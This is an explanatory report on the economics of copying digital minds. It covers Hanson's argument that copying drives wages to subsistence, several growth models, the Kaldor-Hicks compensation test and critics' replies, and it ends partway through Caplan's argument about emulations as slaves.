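# Malthusian copying of digital minds and the surplus for compensating humans

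## What are digital minds, subsistence and surplus?

Malthusian copying is the multiplication of digital minds until each one earns no more than it costs to run. In this report, a digital mind is a mind that runs as software and whose interests matter morally. The word "Malthusian" comes from Thomas Robert Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that human populations tend to grow until the food supply limits them. His argument has a poor record for modern humans, but several economists and philosophers think it would fit software much better.

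Humans may own land or energy that digital minds could put to better use. Trading it could benefit both sides, but copying complicates the trade. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) give a hypothetical case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of digital life for one month of human life, and they think such a ratio would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce. If the digital minds also produce more with the energy than the human did, they can pay the human out of the difference. But if they copy themselves before paying, every copy needs energy too, and there may be nothing left to pay the human with.

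### Minds that run as software

The digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom discuss are machines that have conscious experiences and desires, and can reason and make their own decisions. They assume that a suitably built machine could be conscious, and in 2020 they allowed that such minds might already exist to a very limited extent. Whether the machines are conscious matters more for the ethics than for the economics. The essayist Holden Karnofsky points out in Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* that duplicates of today's humans would be enormously productive even if they felt nothing. Their wages might fall in the same way, but there would be no reason to be concerned for their sake.

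An emulation is a digital mind made by scanning and simulating a particular human brain. The economist Robin Hanson calls it an upload or, in later work, an em. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compares the process to moving a program onto a new kind of computer without understanding how the program works. Researchers would learn how small units such as synapses or brain cells respond to one another, then record every unit and connection in one brain and run the model. If the model of each unit is good enough, the whole should behave like the original person.

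Some neuroscientists want a stricter standard than behaving alike. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail, and calls a model that only matches the outputs a "simulation". The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

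Nobody has emulated a human brain or is close to doing so. Zanichelli and colleagues describe complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, but no method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a five-year effort, amid doubts about its feasibility, to model the human brain from data that scientists have yet to collect. Engineers might instead design a digital mind from scratch. The economics of copying would be much the same, because they depend on the mind being software and hardly at all on where the software came from.

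### Copying compared with raising a child

A copy is a new running instance of an existing digital mind. It starts out identical to the original and then has its own experiences and running costs. Hanson likens deciding to make a copy to deciding to have a child, in that the original weighs the expense, the life the copy could afford, and how much it wants another being like itself around.

Unlike a human child, who needs many years of food, care and schooling before becoming self-supporting, a copy of a trained lawyer is a trained lawyer from the start. Someone has to pay for the upbringing and training only once, for the original. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines training a single emulation for a job and then copying it a million times. Each additional worker costs only its hardware and energy.

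Those two items also make up most of a digital mind's subsistence cost, *s*, which is the least income that keeps one mind running. For a human, *s* covers food, shelter and warmth. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* says a digital person could be free of every material need except computing. Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost of that computing to fall well below the cost of supporting a human body. A wage that keeps a digital mind running could therefore be too low for a human competing for the same job to live on.

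The number of cheap copies can also grow very quickly. Hanson expects the number of uploads to grow as fast as factories can build brains and bodies for them, provided somebody finances the factories. Shulman and Bostrom think population changes that take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime, as long as the hardware's output covers the cost of manufacturing it.

### Malthus's mechanism and the human escape

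In *An Essay on The Principle of Population*, Malthus argued that population, when unchecked, multiplies by a constant factor, while food increases only by a constant amount. A quantity that doubles every generation grows as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, while one that gains a fixed amount grows as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Whatever their starting sizes, the doubling quantity eventually becomes larger.

The mechanism needs a fixed supply of land and a birth rate that responds to income, but not those exact ratios. When labourers earn more than subsistence, they marry earlier and more of their children survive, so the population grows. More people work the same land, and each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. Income per head falls until couples can only just replace themselves, and that level of income is subsistence. If income drops below it, deaths outnumber births, land per worker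 rises and income recovers. Malthus therefore expected the condition of the poor to oscillate.

In this theory, progress raises living standards only temporarily. A better plough raises the harvest, and for a while everyone eats well. Then the population grows, and some generations later the same land feeds more people at the old standard of living. Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2016), says that almost all humans earned near-subsistence wages until a few hundred years ago. If he is right, the theory is a fair description of most of history.

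People in rich countries escaped the Malthusian trap because technical progress raised output faster than population grew. If output grows by 3 percent a year and population by 1 percent, income per head doubles in about 35 years. People also chose smaller families as they grew richer, whereas Malthus's argument assumes that higher income leads to more children.

Hanson doubts that small families will last. If parents pass on their values, he argues, groups that want many children will eventually outnumber the rest, and Europe's falling populations are a temporary aberration. He takes comfort in how slow this process is. Humans can have babies only so fast, and an economy that grows faster than that must make people richer on average, at least until raw materials or new ideas run short. Copying digital minds removes this biological limit. The economist Bryan Caplan, discussing *The Age of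 Em* at Econlib, calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans over centuries, but thinks it will apply once minds can be copied like software. The human escape from subsistence is therefore weak evidence that digital minds would escape it too. Emulations might keep a taste for small families, since they start with a human's values, but Hanson finds it hard to predict whether they would want copies more or less than people now want children.

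### Wages, rent and surplus on a farm

A farm that takes on more workers illustrates the remaining economic terms. It has one field and cannot get another. One worker harvests 100 sacks of grain a year, a second adds 80, a third 60, a fourth 40 and a fifth 20. Each worker needs 20 sacks a year to live, so *s* is 20. The example leaves out seed and tools to keep the sums short.

| Workers | Harvest | Wage per worker | Total wages | Rent | Surplus |
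|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| 2 | 180 | 80 | 160 | 20 | 140 |
| 3 | 240 | 60 | 180 | 60 | 180 |
| 4 | 280 | 40 | 160 | 120 | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 20 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

The extra output from one more worker is that worker's marginal product. In a competitive market, it sets the wage for everybody. The farmer will not pay any of three interchangeable workers more than 60 sacks, because losing one would reduce output by 60 sacks. If the farmer offers less, a neighbour will offer more and hire the worker away. *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (Hicks, 1939) states the general rule that, under perfect competition, the earnings of a factor of production equal the value of its marginal product.

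The field is a fixed factor, an input that investment cannot multiply. For digital minds, the obvious candidates are land and the energy available in a region. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that once machines can replace workers, investment can produce labour like any other good, so growth will probably be limited by some other input that investment can't produce. How fixed that input is depends on the place and the period. Cold Takes, for example, describes a hypothetical digital population that builds spaceships to fetch more energy and metal from outside the solar system.

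Rent is the income that goes to the owner of a fixed factor. With three workers, wages total 180 of the 240 sacks produced, so the owner keeps 60 as rent. Surplus is the output left after every worker's subsistence cost is covered. Three workers need 60 sacks to subsist, which leaves a surplus of 180, made up of the owner's 60 in rent and 120 in wages above subsistence. With five workers, each earns exactly the 20 sacks needed to subsist, but the surplus rises to 200 sacks, all of it rent.

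### The compensation test

Judging whether a transfer of land or energy is an improvement requires a way to weigh one party's gain against another's loss. Economists usually use the Kaldor–Hicks compensation test, which a change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off.

Kaldor-Hicks compensation came out of a dispute over the Corn Laws, Britain's restrictions on grain imports. Their repeal in 1846 helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* traces the dispute to a 1938 paper in which Roy Harrod argued that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if one treated everybody as equal in some sense. Lionel Robbins had held that economists were not entitled to make such comparisons between people. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that they did not need them. In the passage quoted by Feldman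 in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Kaldor says it is enough to show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating everyone who suffers. John Hicks took up the idea in December 1939 and built a wider theory on it.

Suppose a human owns an energy supply that earns her 50 a year, and a digital mind could earn 80 a year from it after covering its own running costs. If she hands it over, the digital mind can pay her 50 a year and keep 30, so the transfer passes. If the digital mind could earn only 40, no payment could leave both at least as well off as before, and the transfer would fail.

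The transfer passes the test as long as the digital mind could compensate the human who gave up her energy supply, even if it never does. Kaldor called the decision to compensate political, and Hicks called it a question of distribution. Hicks was uneasy about this, and wrote that economic progress without compensation had "accumulated a roll of victims". If the losers are compensated, so that some people gain and nobody loses, economists call the change a Pareto improvement. For the transfer to be one, the human would have to receive 50 a year.

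Hicks also warned that governments usually pay compensation by changing taxes, which can reduce output, so the calculation must subtract any lost output. Feldman describes a logical flaw that Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. When a change yields more of one good and less of another, the test can approve both the change and its reversal. This problem doesn't arise in the energy example because money is the only good involved.

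Copying also creates a problem for the test, because the example assumes the same two parties throughout. Suppose the digital mind makes copies before it pays the human, and the copies live on the 80. Unless the copies bring in as much as they cost, the 50 for the human may no longer be there.

### Poor copies and a vanished surplus

People who worry about Malthusian copying may expect competition to drive each copy's income down to *s*, making copies poor. Or they may expect the surplus to disappear, leaving nothing for humans once every mind has covered its running costs.

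On the farm with five workers, the workers are poor, but there is still a surplus of 200 sacks. The surplus would vanish only if the farm also supported ten people who add nothing to the harvest, at 20 sacks each, and the workers' poverty does not cause that.

Hanson predicted in a 1994 essay that wages would fall while total wealth rose. Caplan reports at Econlib that he and Hanson came to agree almost completely on a future in which intelligent machines earn only their subsistence while humans consume well above their own subsistence level. Both also expected human wages to fall to subsistence, so humans would have to live on something other than wages.

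Shulman and Bostrom also predict that wages could sink towards machine subsistence as natural resources run short. Their point about redistribution is more worrying for anyone awaiting compensation, because they say Malthusian growth would make claims to transfer payments "effectively insatiable". Such claims are easiest to picture as per-head claims, which are owed to each mind because it exists, like a basic income, whatever it earns or owns, so every new copy would add another claim.

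## Why might copying push digital incomes down to subsistence?

The prediction that copies will be poor comes mainly from Hanson, who has argued for it since 1994. His first version follows one digital mind through a series of decisions about copying herself. He later developed the idea into a growth model and then a book. Other economists have since predicted much the same wage without assuming that any mind wants a copy of itself.

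### A contract lawyer decides to copy herself

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether the world holds more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her paintings, her spouse and her job, and the copy would start without them. He thinks she might agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. Since the copy could also work as a contract lawyer, her expectation depends mostly on the going wage for that work.

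The copy can start with no money. If contract lawyers earn well above what it needs to live on, a lender can advance the price of its hardware and collect repayments from its wages. The copy starts life in debt but may still be glad to exist. The lender could be the original herself, and the deal might be more like a joint investment, with both sides sharing the risk.

Suppose contract lawyers earn 100,000 a year, and a copy's hardware and energy cost 10,000 a year, including loan repayments. A digital lawyer would think her copy's life worth living if it had another 20,000 to spend on itself, so the lowest wage at which she would agree to be copied is 30,000. At 100,000, she agrees. One more contract lawyer hardly changes the wage, so she accepts the next offer too, and so do her copies, who share her values. Eventually there are so many contract lawyers that clients will pay only 30,000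 for one, and the copying stops.

She might also enjoy the copies' company, and she would presumably dislike their competition. These feelings raise or lower the lowest wage at which she will copy herself, but she still keeps copying until the wage falls to that level.

Hanson accepts that most uploads might refuse such offers, but their refusal wouldn't protect their wages. If a second upload is an equally good lawyer and will accept as little as 12,000, she will keep copying herself after the first has stopped, and everyone's wage will fall to 12,000. A human lawyer willing to work for 12,000 can fill only one job, so other clients still have to pay the normal rate, whereas a willing upload can fill every job by copying herself. The wage therefore depends on the most willing mind that can do the work, and very little on the average upload's taste for copying.

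The argument works only if there is more than one such mind, because a single willing lawyer could limit her own copies to keep her price up. Hanson specifies "even a few such uploads", meaning enough that they can't conspire to hold wages high. There would then be more lawyers than ever, but many former lawyers would have lost their work, and a large share of those working would be copies of one person.

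He doesn't expect this to happen in every trade at once. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, new workers take time to learn a job from their colleagues, and a million copies of one person may think too much alike for creative work. He thinks sameness could be an advantage in contract law, since clients would know exactly what they were getting. The change would take a little longer in a trade for which no upload has trained. Once the wage covered an upload's minimum plus the cost of training, lenders could finance copies to learn the trade.

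### Why the minimum itself would fall

At a wage of 12,000, with running costs of 10,000, the second lawyer's copies live frugally but above subsistence. Copying has stopped at what Hanson calls a values limit, where almost no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making at the prevailing wage. The alternative is a subsistence limit, where uploads couldn't make ends meet on any less. Hanson defines this limit by productivity. A mind can save money by giving up some rest or comfort, but past a certain point it works so much worse that its wage falls by more than it saves. A subsistence income therefore includes whatever rest a mind needs to keep earning.

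If people's values stayed the same, Hanson thinks the values limit would stop the copying first, because few people who would make productive uploads would accept subsistence pay. But he expects copying to change the mix of values. The first lawyer stopped at 30,000 and the second continued to 12,000, so most contract lawyers now have the second lawyer's values, even though neither changed her mind. If a third upload has a minimum of 10,500, her copies will displace the second lawyer's. The winners also have to be good at the job, because Hanson means the wage for a given piece of work. A lawyer who drafts twice as many contracts on the same hardware can undercut her rivals and still live better than they do.

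Selection of this kind works slowly on humans. The Hutterites, a religious group in North America, had averaged nine children per family for a century when he wrote, but they remain a tiny minority. Copying is much faster, and it passes on the original's values intact, whereas many human children reject their parents' values.

Lenders would speed up the change. The borrowers most likely to repay are capable workers who can tolerate a hard life on low pay, so investors would look for them first among people not yet scanned and later among existing copies. Hanson writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that if docile minds turned out to be the most productive, this selection could produce a workforce made up mainly of trillions of copies of each of a few very docile humans.

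Nobody can test this yet, and the result depends heavily on how much people differ. If no competent lawyer would accept less than 12,000, selection among existing people would stop there, and values could move further only as individuals aged or adapted to hardship. Hanson mentions that someone might try to push values further with drugs or even torture, rerunning each experiment from an identical starting point. He doesn't advocate this, and he suspects that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

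Hanson expects that, over many rounds of copying, selection will favour the uploads who get the best long-run return on wealth, rather than those most eager to copy themselves. Uploads who make copies for the pleasure of having many would be more numerous for a while, but would then fall behind in both wealth and population because they would have spent money on copies that didn't earn it back. Uploads who are too reluctant to copy themselves would also fall behind. The best investment may be a copy, a new skill or some leisure. He therefore expects uploads to give up "frills", meaning consumption that doesn't raise long-term productivity enough to cover its cost, but not to become as poor as possible.

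Attitudes to death would change in the same way. Suppose a new copy has a small chance of earning a fortune, but will otherwise run out of money and lose its hardware. People who dread that loss will turn down the gamble, while those who see it as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much will take it. If the expected return is good, those who take the gamble will grow richer on average.

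### What each job would pay

Hanson later described the wage more exactly, as the sum of three costs, in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview from when he was writing *The Age of Em*. The costs are: renting and running the hardware; training a mind for the job, divided by the number of trained copies; and whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive minds to compete for that type of work.

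The second cost per copy falls as the number of copies rises. If it takes 5 million to train a mind for some speciality, each copy has to recover 5,000 if there are a thousand copies, but only 5 if there are a million. The third cost arises because a mind with no rival could charge almost anything its clients were willing to pay, and nobody will train a rival without hope of a return. Both extras should be tiny beside the cost of hardware in a job for millions of copies, but they could be most of the wage in a job for ten.

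The hardware cost depends on how fast the mind runs. Hanson told io9 that running an emulation twice as fast would cost about twice as much, so *s* means little unless the speed is also given. In IEEE Spectrum, he lists what a typical wage would cover: rent on a tiny body, a few cubic centimetres of space, occasional spare parts, a few watts of power, waste heat removal and a network connection.

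In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time engineers have scanned a thousand humans and found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. He calls such wages Malthusian, but this is a looser claim than "subsistence" suggests. A worker who earns four times those costs has a fair amount left over.

High pay for rare talent would mostly disappear. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson points out that the most skilled mind can be as plentiful as any other once anyone can copy it. Wages would still cover the cost of training, but being clever or healthy would earn little extra. Employers today hire fewer lawyers and more janitors than they would if both cost the same, so he expects emulations to include more lawyers and fewer janitors. He assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves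 to fill new jobs and that they haven't organised to avoid competing.

In Hanson's book, most wages go to the thousand most productive clans, a clan being all the copies of one human. In an interview published by MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, he narrowed the group further, saying most emulations would come from "the best few hundred humans". The emulations live in a few dense, hot cities and work perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it. They are poor, but Hanson says they need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness, because their offices and homes are virtual and pleasant scenery costs little. He estimates that their economy doubles every few weeks, based on how long today's factories would take to make their own mass in new equipment and on past jumps in the growth rate.

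Competition to cut costs would also favor short-lived copies. A mind that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs hardware for all twenty-four. As Hanson explained to io9, a copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs only a third as much hardware per hour of work. In the book, such copies do most of the work, so the relaxed attitude to death would be valuable to an employer.

### A growth model with machine workers

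The lawyer's story concerns one labour market at a time. To see what would happen to a whole economy, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built a model in 2001 that leaves out values altogether. Output in the model depends on technology and three inputs:

*Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ*

Here *Y* is yearly output, *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers, and *K* is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how much output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.25 percent. Hanson makes the three exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling all the inputs doesn't quite double output.

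He then splits labour into two parts, *L = H + U*, where *H* is human work and *U* is work by machines intelligent enough to replace humans. Because the model adds the two, they are perfect substitutes, so an employer cares only about their total. An ordinary computer and a machine worker both cost *P* per unit, and *P* falls steadily as technology improves.

Investors can buy either kind of machine, so if both are in production they must earn the same. This is an arbitrage condition: if one kind earned more, investors would switch to it until the difference had gone. Each machine also has to earn interest on its price, and make up for the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. Once machine workers exist, these requirements fix the wage:

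*wage = P × (interest rate + rate at which P falls)*

Suppose the interest rate is 10 percent and computer prices fall at 35 percent a year. A machine worker costing 1,000 then has to earn 450 a year to cover interest and depreciation. If machine workers earned more than that, investors would build more of them, and each addition would lower the marginal product of labour until the wage fell back to 450. Investors would stop building them if the wage were any lower.

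While computers are expensive, a machine worker would earn less than its hardware costs, so *U* is zero and human wages rise with output per head. Once the computer price *P* has fallen far enough for machine workers to pay for themselves, wages start to fall with *P*. A machine worker's wage just covers the cost of its hardware, so if computer prices halve, its wage halves too. Wages may fall below what a human needs to live on, although humans who own capital could still grow richer.

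Hanson estimated the effect on growth with figures he considered conservative. The exponents are 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. The human population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology by 1 percent, while computer prices halve every two years, which is a rate of about 35 percent a year. Without machine workers, the model's growth rate is

(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 35) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3 percent a year.

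With machine workers, the weight of 0.25 on labour moves from humans to computers:

(1 + 0.27 × 35) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45 percent a year.

The top line rises because labour now gets cheaper as fast as computers do, whereas before, the supply of labour could grow only as fast as the human population. The bottom line shrinks because the economy can turn output into more workers as well as more equipment, so growth produces further growth.

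Hanson also tried a version in which only humans do some jobs, perhaps because customers attach status to being served by a real person. Human labour then keeps a weight of 0.05, and human wages rise with world output.

| Who can do the work | Weight on human labour | Growth per year | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 0.25 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines, except in some human-only jobs | 0.05 | 31% | 27 months |
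| Machines in every job | 0 | 45% | 18 months |

Output would grow at 45 percent a year, but the number of workers producing it would grow faster. The equations imply that the machine workforce would double about every ten months, so output per worker would halve every two years, as would the price of computers.

Hanson checked whether these results depended on machines becoming able to do every job at once. In a second model, computers take over one type of job after another, starting with those in which humans have the smallest advantage. Growth still accelerates, and in one example machines go from doing a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years. Growth accelerates much more sharply in a version where technology improves with production experience. Reducing the weight on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months.

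The growth figures depend heavily on computer prices continuing to halve every two years. If prices stopped falling, the same equation would give only about 4.3 percent growth, even with machines in every job. The paper also cites a projection from past growth trends, with large uncertainties, that growth would speed up to a doubling time of one or two years around 2025, which has not happened. The wage result depends less on falling prices, because even if prices were constant, investors would add machine workers until each one earned only the interest on its hardware.

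### Owners who copy for profit

The lawyer could refuse to make a copy, but a machine that belongs to somebody else may have no such choice. Hanson notes that investors in his model can recover their money either from independent machines that repay their debts or from machines the investors own. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. Suppose the farm with one field uses machines that each cost 20 sacks a year to run. Whether or not the existing machines want more added, the farmer will add a fourth, which brings in 40 sacks, and has no reason to stop before the fifth, which brings in 20.

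Ownership also removes the limit set by uploads' values. Copying in the lawyers' market stopped when the wage reached 12,000, because no competent upload would agree to less. An owner who doesn't need an upload's agreement can keep copying until the wage falls to the running cost of 10,000. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson says his conclusions don't much depend on whether the machines are illegal, enslaved, free and renting their hardware, or free and in debt. When wages are near subsistence, a free worker costs an employer hardly more than a slave does, and Hanson told io9 that slavery then offers little profit.

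The wage prediction does not depend on emulations. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk at a conference on advanced AI, Hanson (2012) expected any machine that can replace workers and be made quickly in a factory to cause a population explosion and falling wages.

Trammell and Korinek (2023) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. In their model, owners can invest in equipment for workers or in robots that replace them. As equipment accumulates, each additional unit adds less and labour becomes more valuable, until a robot is the better investment. If a robot costs as much as 100 units of equipment, and equipment has a weight of one third in production, owners build the first robot once each worker has 50 units. After that, extra capital no longer raises wages, because owners divide it between equipment and robots. Trammell and Korinek conclude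 that if machines that do all work can be built, rising wages will eventually make them profitable, however much they cost.

*Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), gives a numerical example with fourteen humans who have different skills. Before AI, coders and writers earn 4.15 each and coordinators earn 2.41, because good workers are scarce. Firms can then rent any number of copies of an AI at a cost of 1 per copy. Even when the AI is only about as capable as an average human working alone, competition from the copies cuts those wages to 2.90 and 1.30, although all fourteen people keep their jobs. When the AI becomes better than every human at both coding and writing, coders and writers earn 0.39 and coordinators earn 0.48. Firms that use only AI break even, so each copy brings in only its running cost of 1. The paper presents these cases as consequences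 of its assumptions, not as forecasts.

Humans can earn high wages even when the cost of machines sets their pay. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which computers can do all work and computing power grows but remains valuable. A person who does a job saves the computing power a machine would have used, and in work that machines also do, competition makes the wage equal to the value of that computing power. Restrepo finds that average human wages end up higher than before such AI existed, even as labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. A digital mind doing the same job would not benefit from the higher wage, because it would have to spend all of it on the computing power it ran on.

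## What could keep digital incomes above subsistence?

Copying lowers incomes only when the number of minds grows faster than the amount of work worth doing. Better technology might create that work quickly enough, as it did for humans after the Industrial Revolution. Otherwise, someone would have to limit the number of digital minds to keep their incomes above subsistence.

### The race between numbers and technology

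Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, analysed this race for the research group Epoch AI. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can take a human worker's place in every task. Barnett's subject is human wages, but the same equations would set the pay of digital minds competing for the same jobs. He starts with

*Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ*

where *A* is technology, *L* is labour, human or artificial, and *K* is capital such as factories and roads. The wage is the marginal product of labour:

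*wage = a A Lᵃ⁻¹ Kᵇ*

Because *a* is less than 1, the wage falls if only *L* grows. If *a* is 0.6, ten times as many workers sharing the same equipment will each earn about 40 percent of the old wage. Barnett thinks something like this could happen soon after AGI arrives. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge job.

Investors would eventually build the missing equipment, so the long-run wage depends on how much output rises when labour and capital grow together, which economists call returns to scale. If there were a second Earth with the same workers, tools and fields, the two Earths would produce twice as much as one, and the wage would stay the same. Economists call this constant returns, and it means that *a* and *b* in the equation add up to 1.

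A single Earth has a fixed amount of land, so Barnett adds land as a third input with its own exponent, *c*, and makes the three exponents add up to 1. If labour and capital both grow *n*-fold on the same land, the wage is multiplied by *n*⁻ᶜ, which is less than 1. Returns to labour and capital therefore decrease, as they did for Malthus's farmers.

The wage can fall slowly. With *c* at 0.1, each doubling of workers and equipment cuts the wage by about 7 percent, so technology has to improve by about 7 percent per doubling to hold the wage steady. Without any improvement, the wage would fall to a tenth of its starting level only after about 33 doublings, a ten-billion-fold increase in workers and equipment. That would take 33 years at one doubling a year, but less than three years at the one-month doubling time that Hanson assumes for the economy in *The Age of Em*. The formula may also understate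 the fall, because it fixes the landowners' share of output at a tenth however crowded the planet gets.

Barnett expects technology to stay ahead of population growth for a long time. More AGIs would mean more researchers and more discoveries, and wages might keep rising for many years after companies deploy AGI widely. But productivity can't grow forever. Growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply it by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once discoveries run out, the number of workers keeps growing while land and energy stay fixed, and the wage falls until it barely sustains the cheapest worker.

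He guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The 30,000-year calculation shows only that growth must stop at some point, so these dates rest on his judgement. The odds are also only about human wages, and copies could still earn more than they need. If a human needs 10,000 a year and a digital mind needs 1,000, a wage of 5,000 is too little for the human but leaves the digital mind a surplus of 4,000.

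### Replies to Barnett

Barnett's long-run result depends on decreasing returns, and Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, doubts that they are strong. Owners of natural resources receive a fairly small share of output today, which suggests that scarce resources limit production only a little. Under constant returns, adding robots that do human work is like adding people who bring their own equipment, so output rises and the wage needn't fall. Trammell thinks people who expect robots to ruin wages often assume decreasing returns without noticing.

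He also describes a way for wages to fall under constant returns. If technology improves machines that work alone faster than it improves tools for human workers, investors will move their capital into those machines. *Wages under superintelligence* describes a more extreme case, in which AI gets more out of every machine than humans can and outbids them for all of them, leaving people with only what they can earn without machines.

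Barnett replied to Trammell that their conditions for a fall were almost the same, and that he found them fairly plausible. They disagree partly about how far ahead to look. Trammell defends constant returns as an approximation for economies not too far from today's, and today's resource costs are weak evidence about a world with a billion times as many workers.

However, constant returns would help digital minds less than they would help humans. As in Restrepo's economy, a human could live well on a wage that a digital mind would have to spend entirely on its hardware. If better technology raises that wage, digital minds earn more than their hardware costs, but only until copying removes the surplus.

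In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) disputes a different assumption, that AI and humans are perfect substitutes. If they were, an AI worth ten software engineers would also be worth ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Even workers with and without a degree are far from perfect substitutes for each other. Engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses because they were better by a similar factor at everything a horse did. If AI's advantage varies from task to task, humans can specialise where they are least outmatched. Tabarrok also expects investment and new technology to raise pay, though he allows that wages could stay lower if factories run out of good sites.

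Specialising cannot protect a copy from other copies of the same mind, since they are perfect substitutes for one another.

*Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* describes the puzzle as a conflict between two well-supported principles. The first is that labour keeps its value as the human population grows, because people find new productive things to do. The second is that producers learn to make a product more cheaply as demand for it grows. Both apply to a digital mind, which is a worker and a product. If its labour stays valuable, manufacturers have a strong incentive to make more digital minds, and its pay can stay well above its cost only if something stops them.

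### Holding the numbers down

Copies of one mind might find it easier than strangers to agree on a limit to copying, because they start with the same values and can guess how the others will reason. Suppose a thousand copies of an accountant limit their numbers to keep their pay at 30,000 a year, when each has running costs of 10,000. If one of them secretly makes another copy, the new copy can give its maker up to 20,000 a year, while all thousand share the resulting drop in pay. The temptation to do this grows as the copies' experiences make them less alike.

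Even a perfectly disciplined group of digital accountants would have to bring in every other mind that could learn accountancy, wherever it ran. Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild* takes its title from Hanson's answers to readers' questions. One such place could undo everyone else's restraint if its copies could sell their work abroad.

Designers could instead build minds that have no desire to be copied, but this works only while nobody builds minds that do. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of the two populations in which every AI in a generation belongs to whichever type grows fastest under current conditions. This assumption means that a reluctant type disappears as soon as an eager one can outgrow it. Real selection would be slower, and might never start if one designer controlled all copying. But owners could still copy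 a mind for profit even if it had no desire to be copied.

Experts who have thought about digital minds don't expect much restraint in creating them. Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) lists cheap duplication and a possible internal drive to replicate among the reasons their numbers might grow quickly. It also says that preventing the creation of digital minds whose collective capacity for harm exceeds humanity's would probably take strong coordination, which is unlikely to come in time. If governments can't coordinate to avoid that danger, they are unlikely to coordinate to protect digital wages.

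A few companies that owned all the capable minds could limit copying to keep prices high, as an oil cartel limits output, but they would struggle to keep rivals out. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. Anybody can download such a model and run more instances of it. A cartel could protect its position for longer if it also controlled the chips or kept improving its minds, but the extra revenue would go to the owners, and the minds would benefit only if the owners chose to pay them or a law required it. Governments could also limit copying directly, but they too would face competition from places that refused to join.

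### Caplan's objections to Hanson's forecast

Caplan accepts that copies would earn only subsistence. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan’s Case For Socialism* quotes his slogan for the future he and Hanson both expect, "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon was an economist who saw population growth as a source of plenty. Caplan's disagreements with *The Age of Em* are about how fast the economy would grow, which people would become emulations, and how their owners would treat them.

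In his Econlib review, Caplan calls the one-month doubling time Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argues that zoning rules alone could slow the building of factories and data centres, and he also expects shortages of key resources and good locations. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that one could have made the same case against the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, which obstacles delayed until people overcame them. He adds that the first city or nation to clear the obstacles might quickly dominate the rest.

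Caplan is right that the slowest step limits growth, and two past jumps in growth are weak evidence for a third. But slow growth would only postpone low wages. A shortage of land or good locations could even cause low wages at a smaller population, because fixed factors like these lead to decreasing returns.

Caplan also asks why employers wouldn't copy the most robot-like humans, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". Hanson replies that work habits have varied enormously without making people unrecognisable. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. He expects emulations to be somewhat more submissive than workers today, but still human enough for economists to learn from the comparison. In *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, he says he can't see how the fall in wages depends on emulations being docile.

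Their sharpest disagreement is over slavery. Caplan (2016) argues that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves, for these reasons:

1. Most humans, and so most legal systems, wouldn't regard emulations as human.
2. Humans would initially control which brains to copy and the conditions in which the copies woke up.
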